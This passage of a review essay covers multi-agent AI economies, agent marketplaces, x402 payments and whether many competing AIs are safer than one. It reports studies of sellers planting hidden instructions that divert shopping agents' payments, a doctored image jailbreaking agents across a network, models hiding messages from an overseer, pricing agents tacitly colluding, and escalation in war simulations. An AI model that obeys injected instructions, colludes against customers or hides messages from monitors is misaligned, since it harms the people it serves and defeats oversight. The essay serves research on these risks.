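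*Institutional AI*, a proposal from January 2026, adds a more specific way to enforce rules. A public data structure called a "governance graph", separate from the agents, would hold the rules they must follow. An engine would monitor the agents, record violations and impose penalties. Regulators could inspect the rules without seeing a company's private code. The rules would apply whatever model an agent used, but somebody would still have to make sure the engine recognised violations correctly.

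Both proposals need some central infrastructure. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or the patchwork AGI could capture this infrastructure and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. Many parties can supply agents to their market, but control over making and enforcing the rules is much more centralised.

### The cost of insulating the market

Insulation may be the hardest part to maintain. The market is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but a dangerous system could use any channel that makes this possible to escape or cause harm. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. A sandbox with no outside connections would be safer, but a supply-chain agent inside it could not place orders.

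They suggest that people should approve code execution, financial transactions and messages before these affect real systems. A fast market could overwhelm those people. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin writes that a system for AI coding agents at the software company Cursor peaks at about 1,000 changes a second. If each change took a person a minute to check, keeping up with that peak would require 60,000 people working at the same time.

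Most changes inside a software project never reach the outside world, so a real market would need far fewer checks. But people would have to approve more outputs as the agents did more useful work outside the sandbox. Businesses that found the checks too slow would have a reason to let their agents trade elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues want to start with narrow, controllable markets to find out which designs work, and they say many of their proposed measures are still undeveloped.

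### Is intelligence collective anyway?

Whether such a network would count as AGI is partly a matter of definition. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of millions of expert modules, one diagnosing eye diseases and another reading legal documents, would be general intelligence, because human intelligence is mostly narrow expertise. But some problems may fall outside every module's expertise. People can often learn an unfamiliar job, and a collection of fixed modules would need some way to do the same.

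In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue more broadly that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. The three researchers expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and to look more like a growing city than a single rising mind. All three belong to Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, and two also work at universities.

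Proponents of the hypothesis draw their evidence from AI from reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. In DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, this working often resembles a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Strengthening this conversational pattern made the models more accurate, and rewarding models only for correct answers made the pattern more common.

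But the debate takes place inside one model. The debate supports the view that good reasoning benefits from disagreement, but it also suggests that a single system can supply that disagreement. All the voices come from the same training, so none has the kind of private knowledge that Hayek thought markets were good at using. The historical argument also applies only partly to AI. People had to form societies partly because nobody can read a whole library or copy themselves, and AI systems are much less limited in both respects.

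Evans and colleagues conclude that policies meant to prevent a single runaway AI may be aimed at a technology that will never exist. This conclusion seems too strong, because a large collection of agents with one owner would fit their description of collective intelligence and could still pull far ahead of everyone else.

### The mathematical case for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue formally in *Position* that specialists beat a single large model. A model trained on many different tasks has to settle on one set of parameters for all of them, which may be slightly wrong for each. Liao and colleagues call this the Average Trap. A specialist can avoid it by finding the best parameters for its own task.

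They also compare how quickly errors fall with more training examples. Leaving out constants, the formulas are

error of one model ≈ N^(−1/D)

error of routed specialists ≈ K × N^(−1/d)

where N is the number of examples, K is the number of specialists, D is the number of dimensions (independent quantities) in the whole problem, and d is the number in the hardest single task. Suppose N is a trillion, D is 12, d is 4 and K is 10. The single model's error is then 0.1, and the specialists' is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, ten times lower.

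This result assumes that a router always sends each task to the right specialist, which may be the difficult part. It also assumes that the single model starts with no information about how the problem divides into parts. Large neural networks can learn some of that structure, and mixture-of-experts models, which Liao and colleagues discuss, send each input to a few of their internal components. The Average Trap matters most when tasks compete for limited parameters, but the error formulas assume that the model has enough parameters to fit all its training data.

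Even if the argument were right, it would also apply to specialists that one company had trained and connected. It supports dividing up the work but has no bearing on whether the parts should have different owners.

### From general agents to superintelligence

Patchwork AGI begins with agents that are not general. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider what might happen after individual agents are about as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks. They are also at Google DeepMind, and Matija Franklin worked on both papers. By their standard, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

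They describe four routes, which can overlap: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, AI that improves AI, and the organisation of many AGI agents into groups. A group might be a fully automated corporation or a market of independent agents. Either could solve problems that no member could solve alone, just as a research institute can take on work too broad for any one scientist.

Digital workers would also be easier to add and manage than human ones. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the long-running improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They estimate that effective computing, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company that already had artificial researchers could run 18 times as many after a little over a year,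 or after nearly two years if its spending stayed flat. An AGI chief executive could talk to every worker directly, so the organisation might need fewer layers of management.

Genewein and colleagues also raise what may be the most direct objection to the patchwork hypothesis. They write that specialisation in today's AI teams is "often superficial". Developers usually give the same generalist model different instructions, and the gains come from working in parallel. Human groups benefit from differences in what their members know, but Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question whether a group of identical models can benefit in a similar way.

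*AGIs as collectives* describes a population of AIs that may start out identical, each generally intelligent and able to take on different roles. Such a population might become superintelligent without ever having been a patchwork of less general agents.

### Single models have caught up with some of the tasks

The observation that most models could not manage three-hour software tasks quickly became outdated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is rough, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests no longer contained enough long tasks to measure it precisely.

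In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can check, but did worse on work that needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest.

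AI skills are still uneven, but a network can fill a gap only if one of its members has the missing skill. If all the available models have poor judgement, trading with one another will probably not fix it. People could supply the judgement, as they might in the hybrid networks that Tomašev and colleagues describe.

The better argument for a patchwork may now be economic. One model can do much of the work that once seemed to need several, but a mixture of models may do it at lower cost.

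### What large teams of agents have done

Cursor's experiments support the economic argument. Lin's team asked groups of agents to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code or the internet. Planner agents divided the task, and worker agents wrote the code. When GPT-5.5 filled both roles, the run cost $10,565. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, as the worker, it cost $1,339. Both versions eventually passed the whole test suite.

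Nearly all of the difference came from the workers, which cost $9,373 in the first run and $411 in the second. Lin concludes that only a few moments in a large task need a frontier model, such as the first division of the work and the main design decisions. The saving came from using a cheap model for routine work, which fits the patchwork argument, but one company chose the models, assigned the roles and paid the bill. Lin's team also tried a single agent working alone only informally, so there was no graded comparison.

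In an earlier version of the system, agents using the model Grok 4.5 had more than 70,000 conflicts, in which their changes to the same code clashed, before Cursor stopped the run in its second hour. Planners that did not know about each other created three separate packages for the same part of the database. In the new version, Cursor required planners to ensure that no two branches of the project decided the same question, added a neutral agent to settle conflicts, and blocked changes to files that had grown too large. Agents using the same model then had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. The agents needed central rules to work together well, even though they shared a goal and had no reason to compete.

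Prime Intellect, the company that trained INTELLECT-1, used a larger team of agents to rewrite its own coding agent in Rust. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how 2,209 agents did most of the work over two weeks. One root agent divided up the tasks and wrote none of the product's code. Each task went in turn to a planner, an implementer, a reviewer that looked for reasons to reject the change, and a verifier that ran the tests. Most of the computing used a single model, GLM-5.3, but the reviewer ran on a different one because an agent is biased when it evaluates code it wrote.

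The agents sent one another 16,758 messages while processing about 229 billion tokens, or about one message per 14 million tokens. They seem to have worked separately most of the time, which fits Genewein and colleagues' view that today's gains come from working in parallel. People set up the checks that compared the new program with the old one, and they found many of the remaining bugs by using the new program.

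Google DeepMind has organised some of its agents more like a research community. It assigned several independent teams, all using Gemini 4, to each of several quantum computing problems. An idea could enter a shared notebook only after Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, had verified it. Every four hours, agents from each team met to compare proposals. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that the agents cut the computing resources needed for a circuit for studying nuclear fusion by a factor of 11.8. The human researchers credited the results to their own knowledge of quantum algorithms and their design of the teams.

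Two other systems of DeepMind agents, running on an internal version of Gemini 4, worked with one human mathematician to prove a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report. The conjecture is a 1984 prediction about number systems in which whole numbers can split into primes in more than one way. Mathematicians had settled the simplest case in 1971 and had been stuck on the next one ever since. Google has also published a proof by one of the two systems, Cogentic, that would, if correct, improve a 1992 guarantee on how fast a computer can factor whole numbers. Google's documentation states that Cogentic needed no human input after the first prompt. As of November 25, the result still needed checking, and Google had not released the files that would let a computer verify it, according to Exame's *Sem ajuda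 humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026).

These are impressive results for teams of agents. But none of the reports compares a team with a single agent using the same model and the same amount of computing, so it is hard to tell how much organising the agents into a team added. The tasks were also unusually easy to check, since a program could verify a proof or compare a database's answers with the correct ones. A market in which agents bought each other's legal advice would have no such test.

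### Why the teams have one owner

In each of these projects, one organisation ran the agents and decided how they would work together. Lin points to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that coordination costs grow faster than the work, so organisations settle into tiers of limited units. Miller and Drexler made a similar point in 1988 when they predicted islands of central direction in a sea of trade, and the projects so far correspond to the islands.

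Tomašev and colleagues expect lower transaction costs to produce a dense network of agents, but lower costs could also favour large organisations. Standard protocols make it cheaper to hire a stranger's agent, and AI makes it cheaper to run a large organisation. A company that uses its own agents does not have to check their identities, negotiate a price or hide its plans from them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that centralised systems of agents may waste less than centralised human organisations.

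A company would still have reason to hire specialised outside agents if they had data, legal permissions or skills that it could not copy. How common this will be is uncertain. Companies that sell access to valuable data might prefer to rent it through an agent, which would favour a market, but they could also license it directly to whoever ran the largest team.

Tomašev and colleagues say their safeguards would be useful even if AGI first appeared as a single system, because several such systems would still interact. This is a reasonable reply to doubts about the patchwork hypothesis, but the safeguards suit a market better than a team of agents inside one company. Monitors who map dealings between agents in a shared market would see only the trades that crossed a company's boundary. If 2,000 agents inside one company developed general ability together, the monitors might see just one customer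 that had stopped buying from anyone else.

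## What AI agents have done in real and simulated markets, 2023 to 2026

The teams of agents at Cursor, Prime Intellect and Google DeepMind each had one owner and one goal. In an agent economy, agents would work for different people, and a seller's agent could profit from the mistakes of a buyer's agent. Most of the evidence on how agents behave in such an economy comes from simulations. These results are easier to interpret than evidence from live systems, because researchers decide what every simulated buyer wants and can therefore measure how good each deal was.

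### Markets that matched agents well

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a plate of flautas from somewhere with live music. The customer's agent searches the listings, messages some restaurants to ask about prices and amenities, receives proposed orders from their agents and pays for one. The customer's gain is

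gain = V × F − P

where P is the price. F is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. V is twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $11 on average, the right order at $10 leaves the customer $12 better off, and a $10 order from a restaurant without music leaves the customer $10 worse off.

When the simulation gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, but the proprietary models still beat a simple rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items and ignored amenities. They did so by questioning the businesses' agents, which had information that the customers' agents lacked. This fits Hayek's case for markets, although the near-perfect results depended on a search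 service that could already identify the best matches.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude agents traded belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. After Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, the agents negotiated for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. Participants rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The volunteers were colleagues, so their agents met little of the deception that a public market would attract.

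Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated labour market called AI-Work. The market lists 16 jobs in each of 100 rounds. Each agent either bids for jobs or gives up the round to train in one skill, and it can do up to three jobs at once. Agents can see one another's public reputations but not their true skills. The platform scores each bid by

score = reputation^0.6 × (client's budget ÷ bid)^0.4

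Suppose a worker with a reputation of 0.8 bids 90% of the budget. Its score is 0.91. A worker with a reputation of only 0.6 who bids 55% of the budget scores 0.93, so it will probably get the job. (The platform adds some randomness before it assigns the work.)

Chiu and colleagues tested eight language models against two fixed rules, and most of the models did better than both. GPT-OSS-120B won 15.0% of the market and GPT-5 won 14.2%, compared with 7.1% and 5.2% for the rules. Llama 4 Maverick won 3.7%. Payment terms mattered more to the clients. Paying for the quality of the work instead of a flat fee raised the clients' average benefit from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale, and it helped under every variation of the rules they tried.

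But in the main experiments, the agents did no actual work. The program drew the quality of each job from the agent's hidden skill, so the quality was always known. A real platform that paid for quality would need a trustworthy judge, which is the problem Bittensor has with its validators.

### Buyers that choose badly

The shopping agents in Magentic Marketplace did worse when they had more choice. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (at its lowest reasoning setting) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 (from about 1,800 to 600, according to Microsoft). Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

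The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the type of business. They hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, though it was about 4.5-fold in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. Accepting the first offer does customers no harm if all the offers are equally good, but the danger is that sellers would learn to compete on speed instead of price or quality.

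Some sellers in the simulation lied about themselves or hid instructions for the buyer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to this. GPT-4o and two small open models were more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest seller.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and some of the weaknesses have since become less common. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels, showing each set of options in two orders. Five models, all open and with no more than 8 billion parameters, picked the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time. All but two of the others took price into account. A milder form of the bias persists, since *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) still reports a strong preference for the first option among AI shoppers. Kireyev's models saw all their options at once, so the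 results do not show whether newer models would wait for a second offer.

Models also differ in how they weigh price against review scores. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. The models' choices implied that one extra point on a hotel's ten-point review score was worth $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for Nano, the smallest version. A business that switched to a cheaper model could end up with more expensive hotels under the same instructions.

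Project Deal suggests that people may not notice when a weaker model bargains for them. Anthropic secretly ran three more copies of its market, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. Cursor saved money by giving routine work to a cheaper model, but in a negotiation, worse prices may cancel out that saving.

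### Workers that underbid

In AI-Work, publishing the winning prices made the market worse for the workers and possibly for the clients. Agents that could see the last round's winning bids undercut them, and the average winning bid fell from 71% of the client's budget to 61%. These agents also tended to train less, though this effect was weaker and depended on how the reputation system worked. The published prices showed what rivals charged but not how good their work was.

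An AI worker can also take many jobs at once, so the agent with the best reputation can win nearly all of them. Chiu and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and 1 when one participant gets everything. The coefficient was 0.70 when all the jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 skills, each with its own reputation score. That result favours a patchwork of specialists over a few dominant generalists. However, the agents acted at random, so the experiment tests the rules of the market and not the strategies of language models.

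### Sellers that keep prices high together

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects that cutting its price would start a price war. Competition law generally prohibits collusion only when there is an agreement, so tacit collusion is hard to prosecute even between people.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit but none to cooperate, and they could not send messages. They quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. A prompt that stressed long-run profit brought them close to a monopolist's profits, while one that mentioned selling more by charging less led to lower prices.

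Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of a price war was one of the causes by rewinding finished runs and replacing an agent's notes to itself with notes from other runs about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they report that the main results still hold with GPT-5.2 on a high reasoning setting.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the experiment to four sellers and four companies' models. The numbers show why high prices ought to be unstable:

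| What the sellers charge | Profit of the seller that cuts | Profit of each other seller |
|---|---|---|
| All charge 2.05, the monopoly price | – | 0.20 |
| One cuts to 1.50, three stay at 2.05 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| All charge 1.33, the competitive price | – | 0.08 |

Lee measured collusion by the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers captured:

collusion = (average profit − 0.08) ÷ (0.20 − 0.08)

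Over 200 rounds, groups of four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and customers stopped buying, not because they were competing.

Lee found that using different companies' models did not significantly reduce collusion between sellers across the mixed groups as a whole. Only the group with one agent from each company colluded significantly less than the average single-model group. Groups that included Gemini colluded more than single-model groups of the models they combined, because Gemini opened with the highest price and the others stayed just below it, so Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning set to the minimum, so stronger models might behave differently.

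Other researchers have found weaker effects. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the two-firm experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the prompt that produced the higher prices, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the other prompt, the average price was below the competitive price. The consultancy Keystone found no lasting collusion when it ran GPT-4o and o3-mini for longer than Fish and colleagues had run GPT-4. Drexler had expected collusion between rival AI services to be fragile, and that seems true of some models and prompts in these experiments but not others.

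The evidence on remedies is also mixed. A warning in the prompt lowered Garra's prices but did not eliminate collusion. Making the agents pay expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a new seller that set random prices lowered them further. But in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), telling GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion lowered prices almost to cost. An instruction may therefore work on one model and not another, and a regulator would have to trust every seller to include it.

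Some evidence comes from real shops, though it involves older pricing software. According to Lee, profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local pair adopted such software, but not when only one did.

### Shared resources and Moltbook

Competitors who hold back in a pricing game harm customers, but a shared resource lasts only if its users hold back. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the boats leave each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Five boats can each take 10 tonnes every month indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50, and the boats catch all of those the next month. Yet each boat gains by taking more while the fish last.

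*Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, by elsiejang1, describes GovSim as a test of whether AI agents can govern themselves as human communities sometimes do. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities could manage shared resources through their own rules. These arrangements tended to last when they had clear boundaries, credible monitoring, penalties that rose with repeated offences and a way to settle disputes. The pricing experiments are poor evidence that agents avoiding a price war would also avoid overfishing. A seller can punish a rival by cutting its own price, but a boat on the lake that retaliates by catching more destroys the fish sooner.

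Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, met almost none of Ostrom's conditions. More than a million agents registered within days, while people could only watch. The agents debated philosophy, swapped technical tips, drafted a constitution and invented a parody religion called Crustafarianism. The economist Alex Tabarrok concluded that the emerging superintelligence "isn't a machine, as widely predicted, but a network".

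That conclusion is hard to support because, as elsiejang1 points out, most of the agents on Moltbook were copies of the same Claude model running in the same control program, OpenClaw. What looked like a culture might have been one model's habits repeated many times. The agents also didn't have a mix of different skills, and the network had no identity checks, no way to settle disputes and nobody watching for dangerous group behaviour. Moltbook showed how quickly agents can fill a network once somebody builds it, but it is much weaker evidence that they can organise one.

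### How one agent pays another

Agents that trade with strangers need a way to pay. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, released a standard for these payments called x402 in May 2025. Stripe, Google and Visa have rival standards, but x402 has by far the most traffic, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). It is named after "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's designers reserved for payments but that went largely unused.

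*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) uses the example of an agent that buys data from a weather service:

1. The agent asks the service for a forecast.
2. The service answers with code 402 and its terms, including the price and the account to pay.
3. The agent signs a permission to move that amount from its account to the service's. The payment is usually in USDC, a token designed to stay worth one US dollar.
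4. The service sends the signed permission to a company called a facilitator, which checks it and submits the payment to the blockchain. The facilitator also pays the blockchain's transaction fee.
5. The service sends the forecast.

The oracle problem applies here too, so the blockchain does not show whether the forecast arrived. The agent also cannot verify that the facilitator did its job properly.

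A buyer may want to know who runs a service before paying. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents' identities on a blockchain, where others can look them up. Registration does not prove that an agent is honest, and a registry that is cheap and open to all is exposed to Sybil attacks. The registry is also difficult to match to actual trade. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other transfer made with that kind of signed permission.

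### How much of the traffic is trade

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined every x402 payment they could identify from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026 on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 traffic. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. They also traced where each payer's money came from and where the recipient sent it.

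| Type of payment | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: an account pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same group of linked accounts | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: no link found | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 29.1% |

Three accounts made roughly 27 million payments to themselves in about two weeks of November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of one another. Another operator's accounts made 31.6 million payments to a single account, which returned 98% of the money to the account that had funded them, leaving only $6,917.

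Operators have a reason to do this, because public rankings count completed payments and some projects use payment volume to promote their tokens. It costs them very little, because the facilitators pay the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000. When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on January 1, 2026, traffic began its biggest sustained fall, though some large operators were shutting down at about the same time. Speculation also accounts for some of the early growth. The surge in October 2025 followed the launch of PING, a token that people could create by making x402 payments.

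Few of the services on offer attracted customers. The main catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but these shared only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. Of the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 still requested payment when Ling and colleagues tested them.

Genuine trade between independent parties was worth an estimated $188,000 to $20.3 million over the 280 days, or about $670 to $72,000 a day. The lower figure counts only unattributed payments to services in the catalogue, so it leaves out any private service that does not advertise there. The upper figure, which is less than half of the headline total, includes every internal payment because some companies may hold accounts for real customers and move money between them.

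The accounts most likely to be real customers, those that paid advertised services, were much more active at some hours of the day than others, while the fictitious payers made payments at nearly the same rate all day and night. This suggests that people were behind many of the real purchases, even if agents carried them out.

The payments also differ from those in the economy Miller and Drexler imagined, in which programs buy from some programs and sell to others. On Base, most payments go from groups of payers to a central account, and hardly any go back the other way or along a chain of suppliers. x402's traffic therefore contains little sign of agents hiring one another. This pattern is not evidence of fraud, since honest customers paying a few popular services would produce much the same one.

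## Whether many competing AIs are safer than one, 2014 to 2026

When pricing agents keep prices high together, shoppers lose money. Far more capable AIs could do irreversible harm, and people disagree about whether many competing AIs would be safer than one with no serious rival.

### The dangers of a single controller

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds research on advanced technology, lists the main objections to putting one organisation in charge. The organisation could permanently impose values that much of the world rejects. Ruthless people would be more likely to win its internal power struggles. An attacker or extortionist would have to break into only one place. A deceptive AI would face fewer independent testers, and public users have often found faults in released models that the developers' extensive tests missed.

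Some of the danger would come before the single system existed. If a nuclear power believed that a rival's AI project was about to take over the world, it might attack first. A winner-takes-all contest also gives every project a reason to skimp on safety. A firm that expects to share the market has less reason to, because it loses only some sales by arriving a few months late.

Having many AIs would make mistakes easier to recover from. If several systems have roughly equal power, people can learn from a faulty one and build better successors, and the sound systems may be able to contain it in the meantime. As Bostrom pointed out, a singleton that goes bad has no rivals to correct it.

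The Foresight essay also lists the dangers of a multipolar world: more groups could get help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, any of the AIs might try to take over, and competitors could get stuck in coordination failures. Which list is worse depends partly on how many systems have to fail to cause a catastrophe.

### Five systems with a 10% risk each

Suppose that five AI systems each have a 10% chance of catastrophic misalignment, meaning that the system has goals that would lead it to cause a catastrophe. If the five chances are independent, then

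chance that at least one is misaligned = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

chance that all five are misaligned = 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

If each of five AI systems independently has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and one bad system is enough for a catastrophe, having all five is about four times as dangerous as having one. If sound systems can always stop bad ones, a catastrophe would require all five to be misaligned, and the danger almost disappears. But if the five are copies of one model, they are either all sound or all misaligned, so under either assumption the risk is 10%, the same as for a single system.

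The table also includes two intermediate assumptions. In the middle column, the sound systems win as long as they are in the majority. In the middle row, there is a 50% chance that all five systems share the same fate and a 50% chance that their fates are independent.

| | One bad system is enough | Three of the five must fail | All five must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
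| Partly shared faults | 25% | 5.4% | 5% |
| Copies of one model | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a partial overlap removes most of the protection, raising the risk in the last column from 0.001% to 5%. In the first column, though, shared faults lower the risk, because there are fewer separate chances for something to go wrong.

Whether several competing AIs are safer than one depends on the kind of harm. If one of five AIs helped somebody release a dangerous pathogen, millions of people could die while the four safe AIs were still working on a vaccine. If it tried to seize control of governments and power grids, it would have to overcome the other four. Having five AIs could therefore reduce the risk of a takeover but increase the risk of a pandemic.

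Each system's 10% risk may also change with the number of competitors. If a race made developers careless and doubled that risk to 20%, the chance of at least one bad system among the five would be 67%. If three of the five had to fail, the risk would still be only 5.8%, and five independent systems would stay safer than one careful system with a 10% risk until the risk of each reached about 25%.

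### Whether the failures would be independent

AIs with different owners can still fail together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that few organisations can afford to build leading models, which means many agents probably run on the same few models. Different companies' models also learn from overlapping data.

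Agents that share a weakness can pass an attack to one another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single doctored image jailbroke one agent and then spread through ordinary messages across a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps it needed to spread grew only logarithmically with network size. If every infected agent passed the image to one new agent per round, it would reach a million agents in about 20 rounds.

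A single company can get independent checks by having models from several developers review one another's work, as Prime Intellect did when it gave its reviewing agent a different model from the agents that wrote the code. Ten companies that all rent the same model have less protection of this kind.

Mutual checks also fail if the AIs can collude in secret. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model hid a message in innocent-looking text for a second model to decode, while an equally capable overseer watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while GPT-2 could not do it. The success rate rose significantly when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. These models are now old, but the newer ones colluded more successfully, and copies of one model share much background knowledge.

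### A safety check that every owner skips

Competition can also lead sensible owners to take risks that none of them would take alone. Suppose that skipping a safety check saves an AI's owner 3 and causes 10 of harm, which all the owners share equally. A lone owner would save 3 and suffer 10, so it keeps the check. With five owners, the skipper bears only 2 of the harm from its own skipped check, so skipping leaves it 1 better off whatever the others do. If all five skip, each saves 3 but suffers 2 from each of the five skipped checks, leaving it 7 worse off than if everyone had kept the check.

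| Owners who keep the check | Result for each keeper | Result for each skipper |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | – |
| 4 | −2 | +1 |
| 3 | −4 | −1 |
| 2 | −6 | −3 |
| 1 | −8 | −5 |
| 0 | – | −7 |

Adding a fourth owner changes the outcome abruptly. With three owners, each would suffer 3.3 from skipping its own check, so all three would keep their checks. With four, each would suffer only 2.5, so all four would skip them.

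The example makes a lone owner look safer by assuming that the owner suffers all the harm. If the owner bore less than 30% of the harm and the public bore the rest, the owner would skip the check even without a competitor. The example therefore supports making owners pay for the harm they cause at least as much as it supports having fewer owners.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of AIs according to whether the agents have the same goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

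In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

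Agents are in conflict when they have different but overlapping goals and reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. This definition covers both wars and skipped safety checks. In GovSim, which tests how agents manage shared resources such as a fishing lake, even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. In a simulation where agents ran eight countries, all five models tested escalated to some degree, even when they had peaceful options.

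Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when the pricing agents kept prices high. It could also defeat safety methods that use one AI to oversee another.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AIs get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because these problems come from the agents' interests, which more capable agents pursue more effectively. Their report barely covers the benefits of having many agents, so it does not settle whether one AI would be safer.

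Whether AIs cooperate may depend on more than their interests. In one experiment, agents played a game that rewarded selfishness and passed successful strategies on to later generations. Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. Developers may therefore be able to train models to cooperate, though a competitive market might not reward them for it.

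Copies of one model might also solve the problem of the safety check. If all five owners rely on the same model, each copy could reason that the others will probably choose as it does. It would then be choosing between everyone keeping the check, with a result of 0, and everyone skipping it, with a result of −7. Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory. Identical AIs would give no protection against a shared fault. They might find it easier to avoid a race, but also easier to collude against people.

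### Cheap bargaining between agents

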